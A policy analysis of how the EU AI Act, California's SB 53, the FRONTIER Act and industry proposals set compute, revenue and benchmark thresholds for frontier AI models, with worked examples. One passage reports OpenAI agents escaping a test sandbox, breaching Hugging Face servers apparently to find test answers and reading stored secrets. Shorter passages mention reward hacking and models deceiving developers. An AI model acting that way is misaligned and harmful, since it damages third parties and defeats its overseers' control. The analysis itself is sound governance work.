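Finally, any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. Unlike an applicant to the Forum, it would not have to convince existing members that it was committed to safety. However, qualifying would not necessarily give it any say over the next set of benchmarks.

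#### What it leaves undecided

Hassabis would let the standards body choose the cut-off, but he does not say who would appoint its board or how many seats the industry would have. He also does not say how the body would combine several benchmarks. A model that is outstanding at hacking but mediocre at biology would be exempt if it had to reach the cut-off on every benchmark, but Frontier-class if one benchmark were enough. The choice between these rules could affect more developers than the exact cut-off scores do.

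There is also no appeal procedure, nor anything like the EU's rules on rebuttal and reassessment. This is tolerable while review is voluntary, but it would be a serious gap if a developer had to pass review to sell its model.

It is also unclear how a lab would lose the status. When the body raises its cut-offs, last year's Frontier-class model may fall below them while millions of people still use it. The developer might remain a Frontier Lab because it once qualified, or it might lose the status and stop having its older models checked for vulnerabilities.

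The essay does not specify who runs the coverage benchmarks that determine whether a model needs review. If the developer does, the scheme depends on it reporting the score honestly. And because the review is tied to release, a developer that keeps a model for its own use might never submit it. Such models already exist. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic had charted three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November.

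The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares plans that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published within five weeks. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, but they disagreed about how much power Washington should have. To determine which models would be covered, Anthropic proposed numerical thresholds, while Hassabis proposed a procedure for setting them. OpenAI offered less detail on either thresholds or procedure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's framework specified the preemption of state laws in much more detail than its threshold definitions and left much of the remaining work to policymakers.

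### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have confirmed little about the body they are planning. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the joint work, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

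The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing unnamed people, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays The Information's account and gives the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It says the authority would support outside groups that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, work out what the laboratories' voluntary promises mean in practice, and set qualifications for auditors.

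The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought the center lacked the resources to do it thoroughly.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of which models and developers would be covered. The authority would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The membership rules were still undecided.

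Having an expected list of companies before any benchmarks exist is odd. The working group may think that Meta's models would score too low, in which case somebody already has a cut-off in mind. Or the first round may consist of the companies that want to take part. That would be a sensible way to start a voluntary scheme, but the first threshold would then be willingness to take part, and capability would be added later.

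The reported plan also lacks the federal backing that Hassabis's proposal depended on. 李 relays that a draft White House order for a public-private regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an agreement within the industry before the government became more involved. A private authority can't ban a competitor's model by itself, and Stan notes that the reports don't describe what enforcement powers it would have.

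The people who run the authority will choose the cut-offs. Asianet Newsable lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, among the reported candidates for chief executive. The possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 cautions that the working group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Since the authority would be classifying OpenAI's models, it would at least need conflict-of-interest rules for an adviser who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

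Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

By early December the authority had apparently not launched, and there were no public benchmarks for a legislator to examine or adopt.

### Coverage by signature

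On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord's signatories promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". But accounts of the two-page document mention no criteria for defining a frontier model. In practice, the accord covers the six companies whose leaders signed it.

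The accord covers only the companies that signed it, which makes its coverage threshold the simplest. It requires no measurement, has no score to manipulate, and leaves no company in doubt about its status. However, the list of signatories reflects who was willing to sign in September 2026. It includes Nvidia, which is best known for making chips, but not Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum. Meta signed but is reportedly outside the first round of the planned authority. A start-up that later trained the world's best model would immediately meet the Forum's definition but have no obligations under the accord, while a signatory whose models fell years behind would still be bound by its promise.

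The accord might not bind the industry firmly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

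The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Congress would then need a real coverage threshold, because the companies that most need the rules might not have signed the accord.

### Pretraining loss as a threshold

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Altman connected the idea to the White House accord in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

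A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text that the developer kept out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

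GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. Pachocki associates this small difference with the step from fluent conversation to useful written reasoning. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

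Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not exceed it until they had met a specific safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then agree on the next limit. Unlike a coverage threshold, these limits would restrict development, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models need reporting or testing.

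Loss has advantages as a regulatory threshold. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training, so duties could begin much earlier than with a benchmark threshold. A loss threshold would also apply to models that the developer never releases. Pachocki points out that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, while loss remained informative.

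#### Which model the limit catches first

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures that IT之家 reported from Kaplan's article can be used to compare two limits, invented here for illustration. One would stop any model with a loss below 0.89, and the other would stop any model that scores above 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

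| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The two limits classify three of the four models differently. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved despite almost identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

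The text of OpenAI's post gives no figures for GPT-4.5 or o3, so the exact numbers come from IT之家's report. But thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart supports the general point that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore probably have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built in that time, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

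Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its loss, so the disagreement is about what this implies. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. On that view, it was not a mistake to catch GPT-4.5 first, because it had more ability still to be drawn out. thezvi finds that GPT-5.5, a much later model, has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which fits this account. Loss may thus be a good early warning that a model could become dangerous, but it is a poor basis for deciding which finished models already are.

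Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a limit by manipulating the loss figure or putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developer did not intend.

#### A number that outsiders can check

A common limit on loss would also require the companies to measure loss the same way, which they do not. OpenAI measures how well its models predict the company's internal code, while Anthropic uses different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI might be 0.60 or 0.90 by Anthropic's measure.

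Even on identical text, a model's loss per token depends on how its developer divides the text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an equally capable model can have a higher loss per token. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenization method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the chart for it. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem. Developers would still need a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outside body to keep it secret.

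IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a capability index applied after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The index would correct the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3, but Anthropic's version is no easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's loss. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator who wanted to use such an index would do better to start from Epoch's version or have an independent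 body run the private tests.

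## Applying the definitions to a model and a company

To find out whether a law covers its model, a developer first estimates how many operations went into training, then works out which of them the law counts. It checks its revenue and spending last, because nearly all the tests of those apply only to developers whose models have already passed a compute test.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

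*C* = 6*ND*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters (those used to process each token), and *D* is the number of training tokens. A token counts again each time the model trains on it.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Learning from the error takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the model and two to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

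The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 200 billion for each token, putting the total in the formula makes the estimate ten times too high.

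The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. This is usually a small share of the total but grows with the passage's length. To decide when it is negligible, the Commission compares a twelfth of the passage's length with the number of parameters, a test that practically any language model passes. The 2020 paper that the Commission cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, instead used the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands. A developer that trains on very long documents should therefore include the extra computation.

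Someone who doesn't know the model's size can start from the hardware instead:

*C* = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The peak has to match the numerical precision of the training run, since an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so a developer can't halve its total by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

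The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The American definitions have no such margin, which matters for a model close to the threshold.

### Which operations count

All computation that contributes to a model's capabilities generally counts toward the EU's 10^25 threshold. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave most details of how to count computation unspecified.

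| Operations used for | EU systemic-risk threshold | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted if the data is private, including discarded samples | No explicit rule |
| Failed experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers | Not counted | No explicit rule |
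| Testing the model | Not counted | No explicit rule |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Not counted | No explicit rule |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into this one | Counted | Unclear if another developer trained them |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the operations for all 100. If a training run fails and the developer starts again from scratch, it can leave out the failed run's operations. If it restarts from weights saved before the failure, it should count the operations that produced those weights, because they contributed to the final model.

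Reinforcement learning requires a different compute calculation because the model generates attempts at a task and then trains on them. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes another 6*N*. The standard formula counts only the training, so a developer that used it would leave out a quarter of the operations. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the attempts, including any that the developer discards.

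Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued against counting post-training compute. The research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning. This was reasonable in 2024, but it is hard to defend now that reinforcement learning can account for so much of the difference between models, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

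None of these rules counts the operations a model performs when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a system that makes many attempts at each problem might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26.

Another problem with the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is that its count of operations includes any "other substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a frontier model, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, and a developer can carry out a long training run without changing how it deploys the model. The definition works for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but the drafters should use a different term for counting operations.

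#### Changing another developer's model

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

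The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to qualify. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original has to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties itself.

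The American definitions are less clear. Suppose a university downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. The university has arguably trained a frontier model if the count includes the original run, but it is far below the threshold if only its own work counts. The second reading is more sensible, but neither definition has a separate test for fine-tuned models like SB 1047's, which would have resolved the question.

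### A model that crosses the line after release

Suppose an established company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This would take 20,000 H100 chips about 84 days at 50% utilisation. The company then uses reinforcement learning to prepare the model for release, and again a few months later to update it.

| Stage | FLOP added | Total so far | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
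|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning before the first release | 1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning for the update | 3 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The update crosses the American threshold even though the company never repeated or extended the pretraining run. If this is its largest model, the company has no duties under SB 53 for the first release but is a frontier developer by the time it finishes the update. In the EU, the update does not change the model's classification. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and this model was above 10^25 FLOP from the start.

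If a different company had made the update, it would have become the provider of the modified model in the EU. The update's 3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 37% of the first release's total, which is above the one-third threshold. An update using 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have stayed below it.

When SB 53 begins to apply depends partly on what the company intended when it started training. If the company had scheduled the large update before it began pretraining, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day. If it decided on the update only after the first release, it became a frontier developer when it made that decision. An enforcement agency would have to look at internal planning documents to tell which happened.

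Fairly small errors can also change the result. If the company has overestimated its total by 12% or more, the updated model is below 10^26. With the EU's 30% tolerance, the true figure for the first release could be as high as 1.07 × 10^26 when the reported figure is 8.2 × 10^25, which would mean that release was already over the American threshold.

### Three developers under five tests

The next comparison uses three invented developers, all of which offer their models in Europe and the United States.

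- **The incumbent** trained the model above. It earns $8 billion a year from AI and spends $5 billion a year developing it.
- **The start-up** trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It has earned $40 million in the past 36 months and spent $1.5 billion on AI research and development in the past year.
- **The open-weight lab** lets anyone download its model, under a free and open-source licence. It used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, distilling the model from the incumbent's updated one.

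The benchmark rule, also invented, covers any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on a test of general and dangerous capabilities. The incumbent's first release scores 82 and its update scores 88. The start-up's model scores 76 and the open-weight lab's scores 84.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | Benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, first release | Systemic-risk layer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
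| Incumbent, after the update | Systemic-risk layer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Systemic-risk layer, unless it rebuts the presumption | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight lab | Lower layer, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

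The definitions give different results only for the incumbent's first release, which falls between the two compute thresholds. The incumbent's finances are far above every company threshold, so they affect its tier but not whether it is covered.

#### The start-up

The start-up is above every compute threshold, but the American financial tests give different results. The $1.5 billion does not count toward SB 53's revenue test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up meets the spending threshold for the "large" tier but falls $10 million short on revenue. Under Anthropic's proposal, its spending alone is enough for it to be covered.

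In the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its public report on each new model would have to describe any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its risk framework. But the bill requires a framework only from large developers, so a start-up without one could leave this part empty. If its revenue later made it a large developer, it would have at least 90 days to publish a framework.

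The EU rule and the benchmark rule give different results because the start-up used more compute than the incumbent but got a weaker model, perhaps because its data or training methods were worse. The start-up could use its low score to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That argument might be difficult to make, since the European Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, and this one is at 15 times the threshold. Good safeguards would not help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. The start-up would have to comply while it waited for the Commission's decision.

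#### The open-weight lab

The lab's model is better than the start-up's and took a fiftieth of the compute to train. It falls below every compute threshold for frontier models, regardless of the lab's revenue or spending. Under the AI Act it is an ordinary general-purpose model, and its licence exempts the lab from keeping technical documentation, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption would end if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

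This result depends heavily on the rule for distillation. If the lab had to include the training of the incumbent's model, its total would rise from 3 × 10^24 to about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass every compute threshold in the table. The EU excludes that training but counts the operations used to generate private training data. A trillion tokens from the incumbent's model would add 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is not enough to change the lab's status. The lab might struggle to calculate this figure, because developers of closed models often keep parameter counts secret.

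Counting the incumbent's training would cover the lab, but also a small company that distilled a weak model to summarise emails. The benchmark rule separates these two cases better, if someone runs the test.

### Who can check the figures, and when

A developer can estimate compute before training because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data when it plans the run. The Commission expects an estimate before the large pretraining run begins. In the worked example, the incumbent would therefore have to notify the Commission before training began. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer has to keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life.

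Outsiders have more trouble applying these definitions. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU Act and Biden's order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The best available evidence is a cloud company's billing records, which show the type of chip and the hours used. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can verify the chip type and hours without learning how the model works.

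For the incumbent's pretraining run, the records should show about 40 million chip-hours. They would be less useful if the incumbent owned its data centres or split the work among several cloud companies. Electricity use gives a rough check in those cases, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation. A counter built into the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even an accurate count of chip-hours would not show which experiments contributed to the final model, so a regulator would still need the developer's own records.

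The EU can demand information of this kind. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to developers at the end of that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that gives false or incomplete information risks a fine, and the office can evaluate the model if the developer's answers are insufficient.

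Revenue is easier to verify because companies already keep audited accounts. A developer's status is largely settled each January under SB 53, but under the FRONTIER Act it can change in any month, usually before anyone has audited the latest figures.

AI spending is harder to check than total revenue. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not list the cost of running models for customers, so a developer that uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers has to split the cost between the two uses. The cost of a failed training run counts as spending even though the run's operations may not count as compute. Anthropic's test has a similar problem with "AI-derived" revenue. If a search company adds AI answers to its results, its accounts won't show how much of its advertising income came from those answers.

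Benchmark scores become available last, because developers can't test the final model until they finish training it. They can forecast its score from smaller models or test an unfinished version, but later reinforcement learning may raise the score substantially. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter. The incumbent would have used about 40 million chip-hours on pretraining alone before it knew for certain whether the benchmark rule applied.

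Once a model is public, however, its benchmark scores can be easier to check than its training compute. Anyone with enough hardware can download the open-weight lab's model and run the test, but they have to take the compute figure of 3 × 10^24 largely on trust. Outside testers can use the incumbent's closed model only as the company provides it, with safeguards that may lower its scores on hacking or biology. They need the company's cooperation to test a model it never releases.

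## Keeping the line current as models change

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers train larger models every year, so the threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Developers also learn to get more capability from each operation, so capable models fall below it.

### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. They start from the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is a weighted average of the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (a factor of 6.3 a year) and a more detailed estimate based on chip supply and spending (a factor of 3.4 a year), which gets three times the weight. They assume that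 40% of the total goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide that compute between large and small training runs in roughly the historical proportions and count the models.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

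Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come near it. The median projection is 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range is 10 to 80 models in 2027 and 61 to 528 in 2030, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them compete at the frontier.

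The 2027 projection is almost due, but outsiders can't check it properly because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. The limited evidence suggests that the median was too high. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26 operations. Anthropic now says that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but began using a figure about a quarter as large after Anthropic's disclosure. Counts based on outside estimates therefore probably include some models below the threshold, though one company's correction doesn't refute either forecast.

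Both forecasts count models rather than regulated companies, and a single developer can account for many of the models. A rising count is therefore a bigger problem for the EU, whose additional duties include evaluating each systemic-risk model, than for the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, which checks a company's compliance with its own framework. A law might also count models differently than Epoch, which treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by further training V3.

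Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this rule stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so an agency could plan its staffing around it. But the rule has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's relative definition. If one company trained a model with 10^27 operations, the rule would no longer cover any model below 10^26, however capable it was. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest training runs to tell whether the rule covered them.

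### Capable models below it

The best evidence that a fixed threshold misses capable models is Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases "considerably less". backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training. California's count includes it too, so SB 53 doesn't require a published report on any of the models below 10^26.

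Anthropic did not say which models it meant. Nesov guesses that several versions of Opus were below the line, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. A company that built only the smaller models would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, even if some of them had advanced the state of the art.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models were below the threshold in 2025, although U.S. government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

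Drawing on the company's own figures, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks better algorithms account for much of the recent gain in capability, IT之家 reports. McCandlish also thinks progress could accelerate without larger training runs as AI does more of the research. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss strong models, which is why Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

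McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see other developers' figures. Still, the proposal is more persuasive than the usual company proposal, which mainly burdens others, because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

#### The Hugging Face breach

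McCandlish's other example is weaker. He said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in a software utility, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred it held the answers to the test.

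According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. An internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

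California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's *reporting* threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold depends on what happened as well as on the model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that developers must report:

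- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls.

A break-in that injured nobody is hard to fit into any of these clauses. The deception clause comes closest, but escaping through a software flaw may not count as deceiving anyone. The breach might well have gone unreported even if both models had used 10^27 operations. OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret, so it is unclear whether compute was an additional reason.

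OpenAI's proposed remedy also suggests that the problem lies in the incident definition. In August it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would change the duty but leave the 10^26 threshold in place.

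Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. But Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable, and Constantin doubts that the rules cover the model that did most of the hacking. California's attorney general took a route that doesn't depend on how much compute anyone used. The lawsuit, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

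The case for the 10^25 threshold should rest on the Claude figures. Anyone who wants a law to cover the next Hugging Face breach should start with the law's list of reportable incidents.

### How fast a fixed line drifts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability one year later. If a model needs 10^26 operations on the day a law takes effect, an equally capable model *t* years later needs:

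*C*(*t*) = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

The compute required to reach a given level of capability halves about every five months, so it falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 15 months. Older estimates of the rate of improvement were much lower. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which would give a legislature more than four years before the same tenfold drop.

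| Years after the law takes effect | FLOP needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | FLOP needed if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 14 months ago. At the sixfold annual rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train then would need about 1.2 × 10^25 now. Anthropic's proposed threshold would therefore roughly restore the capability level that California's threshold represented when SB 53 became law. A year later, it would be too high by a factor of six.

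The calculation makes some strong assumptions:

- **The rate is constant.** It may be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. That is a measure of capability, though, and more compute may explain part of it.
- **Every developer gets the same gains.** McCandlish thinks Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, in which case the line drifts faster for Anthropic than for them.
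- **Dangerous skills become cheaper at the same rate as general ones.** A model could get better at mathematics much faster than at designing pathogens, or the other way round.
- **Outside estimates of training compute are accurate.** If analysts have overestimated the compute behind recent models in particular, efficiency has improved faster than they think.

I would trust the direction much more than the sixfold figure.

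 A drafter who halves the rate still has to plan for a threshold that goes badly wrong within a few years.

Lowering the threshold every year wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If it fell sixfold each year, it would be below 5 × 10^23 after three years. In May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, most of them far from the frontier. A compute threshold that falls to keep up with a fixed level of capability will also cover more and more models whose developers used their compute badly. This is why Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to add other metrics as well as update the number.

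### Two thresholds that governments had to move

American export controls on computers show what frequent updating looks like. The government measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and set these limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Announced | Limit without an individual licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
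| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
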